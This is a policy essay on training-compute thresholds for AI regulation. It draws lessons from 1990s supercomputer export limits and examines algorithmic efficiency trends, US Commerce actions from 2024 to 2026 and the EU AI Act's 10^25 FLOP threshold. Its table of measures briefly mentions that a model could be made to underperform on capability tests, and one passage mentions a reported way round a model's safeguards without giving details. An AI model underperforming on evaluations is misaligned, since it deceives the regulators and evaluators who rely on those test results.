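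The auditors collected a dozen ideas for fixing the system. One was to require a licence for any computer fast enough to make the published list of the world's 500 fastest, so that the limit would move without anyone having to amend it. Supporters liked that the limit would reflect the actual state of technology, but a computer does not become less useful for designing weapons when 500 faster ones exist. An AI threshold that covered only the few largest models would have the same weakness.

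### Replacing the measure

A study for the government had called MTOPS a poor measure as early as 1995. In December 1997, officials, academics and industry representatives met and found that MTOPS still worked for single processors but could be wrong by a factor of two for whole systems. They advised re-examining any measure every two years. Commerce did not replace MTOPS until April 2006.

*Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006), from the export bureau, by then renamed the Bureau of Industry and Security, explains why MTOPS had become a poor measure. Chip makers had given cheap processors extra circuits that handle many short numbers at once, mainly for multimedia. MTOPS counted those operations and so overstated the processors' power for scientific work by up to a factor of two. It also failed to distinguish machines built from such chips from specialised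 vector supercomputers, which apply one instruction to a whole series of numbers and matter more for weapons work.

The new measure, adjusted peak performance, counts only operations on long ("double precision") numbers, in trillions per second. It multiplies the count by 0.9 for vector processors and 0.3 for others, and gives the result in weighted teraflops, or WT. The bureau set the new limit at 0.75 WT, which works out as:

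- **Vector computers:** 0.75 ÷ 0.9 ≈ 0.83 trillion operations per second
- **Other computers:** 0.75 ÷ 0.3 = 2.5 trillion operations per second

A vector computer therefore needed a licence at a third of the raw speed of a non-vector one. The bureau called the 0.3 weight a rough approximation. It also chose the 0.75 limit with Chinese clusters in mind, in effect accepting that it could not control computing power at that level.

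The delay was partly technical, because each alternative experts had suggested since 1999 either raised problems of definition or needed more confidential data from manufacturers. The government also wanted agreement from the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 40 states that coordinate export controls. It proposed the new limit there in April 2005, and the group agreed that December.

The statute may also have contributed. Section 1211 lets the President change the level but names MTOPS as the unit, and Commerce told GAO in 2002 that replacing the unit would require a change in the law. The President sent Congress a report in February 2006 and the bureau switched units, although the text of section 1211 shows no amendment after 2000. A legislature that wants an AI threshold to last could avoid this doubt by delegating the power to change the measure as well as the number.

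The 2006 rule also revealed numbers that officials had forgotten, including a level of 500 MTOPS still used in a provision on licence processing, which the bureau had "repeatedly overlooked" while raising the main limit. Even an agency that regularly updates its most disputed number can leave others out of date.

### Differences from a threshold for training AI

The export rules covered sales of hardware, and MTOPS rated the speed of one machine. Training compute is added up across all the machines used, so spreading the work over a cluster does not get a developer under a threshold. A developer could still stay under it by making a model more capable without more training compute, which is closer to the way new chip designs undermined MTOPS.

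The main reason for raising the export limits, that refusing a licence achieves little once a buyer can get the same computer elsewhere, also applies poorly to AI. A duty to test models or report accidents can still be useful when many companies have equally powerful models, as long as the regulator has authority over those companies. The spread of a capability is a reason to raise an AI threshold only if models below the new threshold no longer need watching. The White House kept leaving out this security question.

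Rules on domestic AI developers might be easier to enforce than the export limits were. By January 2002 the Commerce Department had a backlog of about 700 checks on how foreign buyers were using American computers, and the Chinese government decided when inspectors could visit. A regulator could demand training records directly from a domestic developer.

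## How a training-compute threshold goes out of date

Training records would show a regulator which models exceed the threshold, but the threshold could be set at the wrong level. Developers keep making their training runs larger, so a fixed threshold covers more models every year, including many that have fallen well behind the frontier. They also keep learning to reach the same capability with less compute, so the threshold misses models that would once have needed enough compute to exceed it. A legislature can raise the threshold to cover fewer models or lower it to include the ones it misses, but it cannot do both with a single threshold.

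Most of the laws and proposals set the threshold at either 10^25 FLOP, as in the EU's AI Act, or 10^26, as in President Biden's executive order of October 2023 and several later US measures. OpenAI released GPT-4, which was over the lower threshold, in March 2023, before the EU had settled the Act's text. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimates that training GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. The first model that Epoch AI placed above 10^26 was Grok-3, which Elon Musk's xAI released in February 2025.

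### Less compute for the same capability

Suppose that the compute needed for a given capability halves every h months. If the capability takes C0 now, then after t months it takes

C0 × 2^(−t/h).

With a halving time of 8 months, something that takes 10^26 FLOP today takes an eighth of that in two years:

10^26 × 2^(−24/8) = 1.25 × 10^25 FLOP.

A model with that capability would then be far below a threshold of 10^26 and only just above one of 10^25.

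The 8-month figure comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), in which Anson Ho and colleagues studied models from 2012 to 2023. Their 95% interval ran from about 5 to 14 months. Most later estimates show faster progress. Ho reviewed them in February 2026 in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* and guessed that the compute needed is now falling tenfold a year, with an 80% range from twofold to fiftyfold. He warned that his answer might change from one day to the next.

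The newest estimate is slower, at about 2.5 times a year. It comes from *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026), which pools four studies. But the main study measures the compute needed to run a model, which a training threshold does not count. Epoch AI's guess is therefore the better guide here, despite its wide range.

| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Halving time | Needed after two years for what took 10^26 FLOP |
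| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 2.8 times | 8 months | 1.25 × 10^25 |
| Tadepalli, October 2026 | 2.5 times | 9 months | 1.6 × 10^25 |
| Epoch AI, February 2026, low end | 2 times | 12 months | 2.5 × 10^25 |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10 times | 3.6 months | 1 × 10^24 |
| Epoch AI, high end | 50 times | 2.1 months | 4 × 10^22 |

The range is so wide partly because developers publish little about their compute. One common method, which *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses as a check, is to take a level of capability and look for later models that reach it with less compute. A single unusual pair of models can badly distort the result. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the compute, which implies that efficiency improves by a factor of 5^12, or 244 million, a year. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress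 Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from MIRI, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks from AI, gives one of the highest estimates that people defend. It reaches that figure by giving subjective weights to different levels of capability.

The formula also assumes that every developer gets the same saving, whatever the size of its training run. Experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) give reason to doubt that. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. The study attributed 88% of the gains it extrapolated for 2017 to 2023 (on a logarithmic scale) to the switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and data, both of which help more at larger scales. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats this bias towards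 large training runs as established.

If that is right, small developers save less than the formula predicts, and it will take longer before cheap training runs can produce dangerous capabilities. But the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP and the study extrapolated to 10^23, which is still a hundred times below the EU's threshold.

At Epoch AI's best guess, a regulator would have to cut its compute threshold a hundredfold in two years to continue to cover models of the same capability. *The Closing Window* (2026) says that if the compute needed fell so far that one consumer graphics card could train a catastrophically dangerous model, governing AI through compute would probably become infeasible.

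### Larger training runs

According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the compute behind frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. If the largest run today took 10^26 FLOP, then on that trend the largest in two years would take

10^26 × 5^2 = 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP.

Over two years, a threshold that kept pace with the largest training runs would have to rise 25-fold, while one that tracked a fixed capability would have to fall by a factor of 100, on the best guess. The first threshold would then be 2,500 times the second.

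Training a model above the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP is becoming routine. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculates that one site could complete more than 20 runs a month, each using twice that much compute. Lee expects a Microsoft site to manage more than 225 a month by the end of 2027.

However, the largest runs may not have kept up with the trend. In September 2026 Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, from July 2025, as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, barely more than Grok-3's 4.6 × 10^26. Fivefold yearly growth from Grok-3 would have produced a run of about 6 × 10^27 FLOP by September 2026. Developers have either been using their compute for other things or stopped revealing how much they use, and probably both.

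### How many models the thresholds catch

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025), from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), forecasts model releases by projecting the world's AI compute, assuming that 30 to 40% of it will go into training models for release, and dividing that share among large and small models in roughly the proportions of 2017 to 2023. The table gives the median forecast for the total number of models released by the end of each year, with the 90% range in brackets.

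| End of year | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2024 | 23 (18–27) | 0 |
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) similarly projects about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, though its scenarios for 2030 range from 61 to 528.

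The forecasts have held up so far, though the test has been easy. Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25, which runs to mid-2025, has 33 entries, already within GovAI's range for the end of that year. Two are estimated to be above 10^26, and Grok 4 brings that total to three, the bottom of GovAI's range for models above 10^26. The count is also getting less reliable. Epoch AI had good data for only 9 of the 33 models, gave no figure for 8, and could not rule out that 22 others also exceeded 10^25. When it infers compute from benchmark scores, it is off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

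These totals also differ from a regulator's caseload because they include models that developers have withdrawn or never offered in the regulator's territory. They leave out companies that modify someone else's model and may take on duties of their own.

Catching all these models is also not clearly a mistake. A model trained with 10^26 FLOP in 2028 should be more capable than one trained with 10^26 in 2025. If the legislature was right to worry about the 2025 model, it has at least as much reason to worry about the later one, unless defences have improved. The regulator's workload will certainly grow, but failing to catch a model that should be covered is a more serious error, because nobody examines it.

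### Capability that training compute does not show

GPT-5 is the clearest example of a newer model that outperformed a predecessor trained with more compute. Each earlier GPT model had used roughly a hundred times the compute of the one before, and Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 FLOP of pretraining, the initial stage of learning from text, to continue the pattern. OpenAI instead used less training compute than it had for GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* explains that the company used a smaller model and put more effort into post-training, which refines the model after pretraining.

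GPT-5 set a new high on Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities in August 2025, yet it may have been trained with less compute than the 10^26 FLOP threshold. Epoch AI's rough estimate for GPT-4.5 is 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, and GPT-5 used less. A comparison with Grok 4 gives a higher figure for GPT-5, a fifth of Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which is almost exactly at the threshold. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that the top score had risen from 150 to 166 by September 2026, with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The largest known training run had not changed, although undisclosed ones may have grown.

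Much of the gain comes from reasoning training, a form of post-training that teaches a model to work through a problem at length before it answers. Epoch AI compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, which was probably the same model with reasoning training added. GPT-4o scored 48% on a test of graduate-level science questions and 50% on hard mathematics problems, while o1 scored 77% and 95%. The extra training probably took less than a tenth of the compute used to pretrain GPT-4o. A threshold based on total training compute counts a FLOP of reasoning training the same as a FLOP of pretraining, even though reasoning training adds far more capability per FLOP.

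The Chinese company DeepSeek came close to o1 within months, with a model that was under even the EU's threshold. DeepSeek's report on V3, the base model, gives 37 billion active parameters (the part of the model that handles each token) and 14.8 trillion training tokens. By the usual rule of thumb that is

6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

In R1-Zero, an experimental version of R1, reasoning training added about a fifth to the training compute, for a total of roughly 4 × 10^24 operations. It raised the model's score on a mathematics competition from 10% to 71%.

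This imbalance may not last. Epoch AI reported that developers were increasing the compute used for reasoning training about tenfold every three to five months, so reasoning could soon account for most training compute. A threshold would then reflect more of the development effort, but lawmakers would still have no fixed rate for converting compute into capability.

Inference compute is harder to count toward the threshold because the company or its customers use it after training has ended. A reasoning model generally does better when it can work on a problem for longer. Tools also help. OpenAI's o3 scored much higher when it could use them. A developer can therefore make a product considerably more capable after release without increasing its training compute.

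In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model to imitate a large "teacher", and usually counts only the student's training compute, leaving out the teacher's. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the training compute. Meta used the method for its smaller Llama 4 models. Developers also use large models to write training data for other models. The EU's AI Act counts the compute used to generate this data, but the Biden order did not. Neither clearly covers the compute used by models that grade answers during reasoning training.

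Distillation weakens a compute threshold less at the frontier, because someone has to train the teacher model first. It mainly helps developers behind the frontier reach a capability that a larger model already has. This is a problem for a law meant to track a dangerous capability wherever it appears, but less of a problem for a law meant to give early notice of new capabilities.

### A verdict or a first filter

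In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), Sara Hooker, then head of the research lab at the AI company Cohere, called compute thresholds shortsighted and likely to fail because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and keeps changing. Small models were outperforming much larger ones from a year or two earlier, developers could improve a model after pretraining with little extra compute, and nobody could reliably predict which abilities would appear at what scale. She also noted that no model then in use met the 10^26 criterion, so the US order covered risks that larger models might bring but not existing harms. If governments did use compute, she wanted the threshold to change as the field did and to be one part of a broader measure of risk.

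In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler accepted that compute is an imperfect proxy for risk. As Kumar and Manning summarise their defence, a threshold works as an initial filter for models that deserve a closer look, but should not by itself decide what a developer has to do about the risks. The Institute for Law & AI takes the same position in *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*. It adds that a regulator can verify compute after training, and says the law should include a way to update the threshold.

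The filter argument is a good answer to overcounting. If crossing the threshold only means notifying the regulator and running some tests, the developer of a harmless model has little extra work, and the regulator can lift further duties based on the results. The argument works poorly for dangerous models that stay under the threshold, because they never get the closer look. A filter should therefore be low and the duty attached to it light. In the examples above, a threshold of 10^25 would have comfortably covered GPT-5, while 10^26 might not have, and neither would have covered DeepSeek's model.

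Regulators may also come to treat the threshold as the final decision on which models pose systemic risk, rather than as a first screen. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, notes that the EU's Act only presumes that models above 10^25 FLOP pose systemic risk, and that the Commission can designate others. He expects the threshold to matter more than the word "presumption" suggests, because an office with few staff needs a clear cutoff. He also thinks that regulators have quietly relied on knowing the handful of companies at the frontier, which gets harder if more companies can reach it without enormous training runs.

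### Other ways to pick out models

| Measure | When it is available | Why it drifts | How a developer could game it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed amount of training compute | Before training | Larger runs; more efficient methods | Distil from a teacher whose compute does not count |
| Capability tests | After training, and again after upgrades | Models outgrow the tests | Train for the test, or have the model underperform |
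| Distance from the largest run | Before training, if the regulator knows the largest run | Rises with each record run | Under-report compute |
| Training cost | Roughly, before training | Cheaper chips; more efficient methods | Set a low internal price for its own chips |

Capability tests would have flagged DeepSeek's model. But the developer can already use a model internally by the time anyone can test it, and the score depends on the tools and inference compute the testers allow.

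A moving threshold would keep the regulator's workload steady. Kumar and Manning consider one that covers every new model whose training compute is within a factor of ten of the largest so far, with the regulator resetting the reference point every three months, say. Their median forecast is 14 to 16 covered models a year through 2028, with a range of 6 to 35. With Grok 4 as the largest run, the threshold would now be 5 × 10^25 FLOP. But as with the "500 fastest computers" idea for export controls, a model would drop out of coverage merely because somebody else had trained a bigger one.

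Companies already track training cost, but a threshold based on it would also go out of date in two ways. Chip performance per dollar has grown by 49% a year since 2023, so a fixed sum buys about 2.2 times as much compute after two years. The compute used in the largest runs grows 25-fold in that time, so a cost threshold would still catch more models each year. It would also miss a given capability sooner than a compute threshold does, because the capability needs less compute over time and each unit of compute gets cheaper. Epoch AI's best guess is that these two effects together cut the cost of reaching a given capability about 15-fold a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of using a model to reach a given benchmark score has also fallen, by a factor of 5 to 10 each year.

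Every measure based on compute also depends on honest reporting. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) notes that the EU and the Biden order both relied on companies' own figures and had no independent technical way to check them. A regulator can audit a developer's records only if it knows which developers to audit.

The most workable design probably combines a compute threshold with tests. A low threshold would give the regulator notice before training starts, and test results would then determine which duties apply. To miss fewer models, the law could also cover any model that matches the test results of those already in scope, whatever its training compute. The regulator would then need to run inexpensive tests on widely used models from companies that had never reported to it.

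## The US Commerce Department's AI rules and orders, 2024 to 2026

Between September 2024 and June 2026, the US Commerce Department tried to control frontier AI through three procedures: an ordinary proposed rule, an interim final rule and a private letter to one company. The proposed rule took more than ten months to appear and never became binding, while the letter worked within hours. Since one department handled all three, comparing them shows fairly directly how much time procedure takes and what a government gives up by skipping it.

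### The reporting rule that never became final

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, directing Commerce to collect reports from the developers of the most powerful models under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government survey industries that matter for national defence. Developers would have to describe their training plans, their safety test results, and how they protected their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft.

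The order covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if they learned mainly from biological sequences. Those thresholds were placeholders, and from the start the order delegated to Commerce the job of setting technical conditions and keeping them current. The order's definition was less flexible in one respect, because it also required a model to have "at least tens of billions of parameters". A smaller model that matched the capabilities of the larger models of 2023 would not have met that requirement.

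Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) ran a pilot survey in 2024 without needing a rule, but it chose notice-and-comment rulemaking for a permanent reporting system. On 11 September 2024, 317 days after the executive order, it proposed that companies report every quarter if they were training a model with more than 10^26 operations or planned to within six months. At the rate METR measured for models since 2023, the length of tasks that AI can complete grows about fivefold in 317 days.

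BIS never issued a final rule. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, 448 days after it was signed. The bureau could probably have continued the rulemaking under the Defense Production Act, which was still in force, but the new administration did not want to.

The threshold was not yet out of date when Trump revoked the order, since Grok-3 did not cross it until a month later. It would have become a problem that August with GPT-5, which may have fallen below it. Commerce could then have lowered the threshold, but it is unclear whether it would have done so.

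Slowness did matter in another way, because the next administration could leave a proposed rule unfinished without explaining why. If BIS had finished the rule before the election, that administration would have had to give reasons for repealing it, as the Supreme Court required in the airbag case.

### A threshold that moved by itself

A week before Biden left office, BIS issued a much larger measure. BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025) presents what became known as the AI Diffusion rule, which restricted exports of advanced chips and, for the first time, of some model weights. The interim final rule took effect on publication, but BIS gave companies 120 days, until 15 May 2025, to comply with most of it.

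Officials did not necessarily write the rule quickly. BIS skipped the public part of the process, as it had with the computer export limits of the 1990s, but still did the internal work. Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025), a law firm's note to clients, calls the rule the product of a broad interagency process.

For model weights, the rule created a new entry on the export control list, numbered 4E091. A developer that wanted to send weights abroad would have worked through four questions:

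1. Did training take more than 10^26 operations? If not, the entry did not apply. BIS treated training compute as a reasonable proxy for a model's performance, as the law firm Perkins Coie explains.
2. Has the developer published the weights for anyone to download? Published weights were exempt, because BIS judged that the benefits of open models outweighed the risks for the time being.
3. Is the model less powerful than the best published model? If so, it was exempt too.
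4. Does a licence exception apply? If none did, the developer needed a licence, whatever the destination.

The third question is what let the threshold move. If compute stands for power, as it did in the first question, the effective threshold was

T = max(10^26, compute of the most powerful published model).

If a company had published a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, closed models trained with between 10^26 and 3 × 10^26 operations would have dropped out of the controls that day, without an amendment, a comment period or any decision by an official.

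BIS reasoned that anyone who wanted to misuse a model could download the best open one, so requiring a licence for a weaker closed model would protect nobody. Officials had used the same argument to raise the computer speed limits, but it is much easier to check whether someone has published a model's weights than to predict what manufacturers will soon sell.

However, the design could raise the threshold but never lower it below 10^26, so it did not cover capable models that needed less compute. A closed model trained with as little compute as DeepSeek's reasoning model would have been exempt. Any developer, including one in China, could also raise the threshold by publishing, and nobody had to assess whether the newly exempt models were dangerous. The third question might also have been hard to answer, because judging which model is "less powerful" requires an agreed ranking once compute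 is no longer a good guide to performance.

By the spring of 2025, Grok-3 was still the only released model known to exceed the rule's threshold. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, Commerce announced that it was rescinding the rule, so it was never tested. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* reports that BIS told its enforcement officials not to enforce the rule and promised to issue a formal notice and a replacement later. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* observed that the form of the replacement was unclear.

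Commerce's stated reason for dropping the rule was that it was burdensome and "would have stifled American innovation". It did not argue that the threshold for models was outdated. That threshold was also part of a package with country-by-country caps on chip exports, and Commerce dropped both together.

### The voluntary order of June 2026

The Trump administration returned to the subject after Anthropic announced in April 2026 that its Mythos model was unusually good at hacking. The president was due to sign an order on 21 May but rejected the draft hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, describes the version he signed on 2 June as scaled back.

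*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) contains no compute threshold. It gives several agencies 60 days to set up a classified process for testing the cyber capabilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency then decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners. Under a further clause, nothing in the order authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance.

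This avoids two difficulties with the earlier rules, because the agency can change the threshold whenever it likes and the threshold depends on what a model can do. Classified tests are also harder for a developer to train for. But companies lose the chief attraction of counting compute, which was that they could work out in advance whether a model would qualify. They cannot read the criteria, so they have to ask the agency.

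### The letter to Anthropic

On 12 June, ten days after the order, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the government ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched both models off for everyone.

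Commerce used an "is informed" letter, in which BIS privately tells a single company that it now needs a licence to export something. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that BIS had sent such letters fairly regularly to makers of chips and chip-making equipment, usually about particular customers in China. No earlier letter had covered all foreigners worldwide.

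The legal basis was doubtful at several points, which Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* sets out:

- Commerce relied on a regulation about military-intelligence uses in a defined set of countries, such as China and Russia, but applied it to all foreign nationals. It did not identify the military uses it had in mind.
- Export law covers the "release" of technology to a foreigner. Someone who types a question into Fable gets an answer and never sees the weights, and BIS had said in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release.
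- Commerce could reply that users can distil a model from its answers. But people can also reverse-engineer software, with effort, and the rules on releases to foreigners in the United States still exempt programs in their executable form.

Commerce would have been in a stronger position if it could have placed the models on the export control list, but the entry for model weights was in the Diffusion rule, which the department had rescinded a year earlier.

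Commerce also cited a law on interim controls for emerging technology. On 18 June, members of Congress wrote to ask whether Commerce had followed that law's interagency and public notice process, and what the factual basis of the risk was (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026). On 23 June, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its authority, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026).

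A week after the lawsuit, on 30 June, Commerce lifted the controls, and Fable 5 was available again worldwide on 1 July. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports three conditions from a letter by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, to cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the option of reimposing the controls. Anthropic therefore had continuing duties, but the government had published no rule that would apply to other developers.

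It is hard to say whether the emergency was real, because outsiders have had little evidence with which to check either Anthropic's account or the government's. Anthropic says officials described a narrow way round Fable's safeguards, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It also says other companies' models could do the same. The company had an obvious interest in playing the problem down. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks. S&P Global (2026) reports that he attributed the evaluation to another part of Commerce, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and said the letter had not gone through an interagency review because it did not need one.

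### The request to OpenAI

The next intervention came from the White House, not Commerce. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that the White House offices for cyber policy and for science and technology asked OpenAI to restrict the launch of GPT-5.6. It was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to do this before a launch.

OpenAI had been showing the model to officials for about a month. According to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026), the company knew it might have to stagger the release, but did not expect the government to approve customers one by one and limit the launch to around 20 partners. OpenAI released the restricted version on 26 June and said in its announcement that such a process should not become "the long-term default". The administration had cleared a broad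 launch by 8 July.

| Measure | Procedure | Time before it had effect | How it ended |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reporting rule | Notice and comment | 317 days to a proposal; never binding | New president, on day 448 |
| AI Diffusion rule | Interim final rule | 120 days before companies had to comply | New administration, 2 days before that date |
| Voluntary framework | Executive order | About 60 days | Still in use |
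| Controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Private letter | Hours | Agreement with Anthropic after 18 days |
| Limits on GPT-5.6 | Informal request | A day after the request became public | Government approval 12 days after launch |

Rulemaking did take longer than a model generation, but the first two measures ended because the presidency changed, not because the technology had overtaken them. Faster procedure would not necessarily have saved them, since the Diffusion rule was complete and formally in force when Commerce dropped it. A threshold set in statute would be harder to update than either measure, but also much harder for a new administration to discard.

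Commerce was able to issue the letter quickly partly because it named two products and did not have to define a frontier model. A list of names does not become outdated as a compute threshold does when the frontier moves, but the next developer cannot tell from it whether its own model would be covered. The letter also came after the public already had the product, as a car recall does.

### Whether this amounts to licensing

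Kessler was asked at the hearing how the government could get the next developer to come forward voluntarily. He answered that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if its developer did not follow the pathway in the June order.

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats, argues that the framework is voluntary in name only. It points out that the executive now decides, without explicit authority from Congress, what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August and declined to publish it. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026), in the legal publication Lawfare, notes that in October outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered or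 who had access to it. Adam Conner wrote both pieces, so they represent one critic's view. But *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the right, reached the same view in June, and its author had predicted this outcome when the president signed the order.

Conner mainly worries that an administration that picks "trusted partners" in secret could abuse that power by favouring its friends, or by holding back one company's model while a competitor's goes ahead. He has no example of this happening with a release, but the government's other fight with Anthropic gives him grounds for concern. The Defense Department has tried since February to designate the company a "supply chain risk".

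The administration's approach can also be defended. The order explicitly rules out reading it as a licensing scheme, and officials present the arrangement as cooperation. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Kessler told the House committee that he did not think more regulation meant more national security, although he expected further rules on frontier releases. If officials had found a serious risk in a model already on sale, a public comment period would have been useless, and publishing the details could have helped attackers. The restrictions were also brief. Conner himself accepts that the action on Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

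The argument that this is licensing seems right in practice, because a company that needs the government's approval to launch, and has seen a competitor shut down overnight, has little choice. The argument is weaker legally, because a developer that refused could go to court with a decent chance of winning. A Just Security article on the June order argues that a mandatory permit scheme would need a basis in statute, which the order does not invoke. No developer has much reason to test this, since a few weeks' delay would hurt it less than a long fight with a government that also buys its products.

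Anthropic and Conner both want Congress to give the government the power to block or restrict models, with published criteria and safeguards such as court review. The dispute is therefore more about what officials must disclose when they act within days than about whether they should be able to act that quickly. The MONITOR Act, a bill now in Congress, would require approval before release. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes it as in effect formalising the current approach.

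### The SI Force and its deadlines

The administration has since turned to agreements with several companies at once. On 29 September 2026 it announced an accord with six of them: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. In early October it announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, or SI Force, as CBS News reported in *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The task force adopted its charter in mid-October, Gold (2026) reports in *White House's AI task force gets to work*.

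The accord contained four commitments and no dates. On 3 December the White House published some. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, lists what each company has agreed to do:

- **By 31 December 2026:** hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls.
- **By 31 January 2027:** have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

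The auditors were appointed 93 days after the accord, less than a third of the time BIS needed to propose a reporting rule in 2024. The process was this fast because the accord left out most of what makes a rule slow to write. The pledges are voluntary, the companies set their own minimum standards, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

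## The European Union's power to update its AI threshold

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets its threshold for frontier AI at 10^25 FLOP. Because the threshold is in a statute, a change of government cannot easily remove it, but the European Commission, the EU's executive, has a standing power to amend it without a new law. As of early December 2026, the Commission appears never to have changed the number, although governments, companies and outside experts had all asked it to.

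### A bill overtaken by ChatGPT

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 as a law about uses of AI. The proposal banned a few uses, such as social scoring, and placed heavy duties on "high-risk" uses and few or no duties on the rest. A general-purpose model fits this scheme badly because it has no specific purpose that would put it in a risk category, as *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) points out.

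The elected Parliament and the Council of the EU, which represents national governments, had to agree on the final text. The Council settled its position on 6 December 2022, six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. That position included a few provisions on general-purpose systems but left the details for the Commission to settle later. By January 2023, ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million monthly users. In June, Parliament adopted the first version of the bill that took full account of general-purpose systems, including a definition of "foundation models".

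France, Germany and Italy wanted codes of conduct for these models instead of binding rules. Agence Europe reported that Parliament's approach seemed to have prevailed, and the two sides reached a deal on 9 December 2023. The final text replaced the term "foundation model", which had lasted about six months, with "general-purpose AI model".

This is the clearest case of technology overtaking a legal definition during drafting, and it happened within 20 months of the proposal. But because the bill had not yet passed, lawmakers were able to repair it about a year after ChatGPT's release. The definition they settled on should last longer than the original scheme because it describes a model's ability to perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently.

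The compute threshold they added alongside it is more likely to become outdated. CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, sees such thresholds as a significant departure from the Act's original approach, which was meant to be technology-neutral.

### Presumption, rebuttal and designation

Developers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk" have extra duties. They must evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft and attack. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 51* reprints the provision that decides which models these are. There are two ways in:

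- **High-impact capabilities.** The model's capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes this of any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP.
- **Designation.** The Commission decides that a model has equivalent capabilities or impact, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. It has to consider the criteria in Annex XIII, which include the model's size and training data, its test results, its autonomy and its number of users. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) notes that only one of the criteria concerns compute.

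The capability test therefore becomes more demanding as the most advanced models improve, while the compute threshold remains at 10^25 FLOP. A model from 2023 could exceed that threshold but no longer be close to the most advanced.

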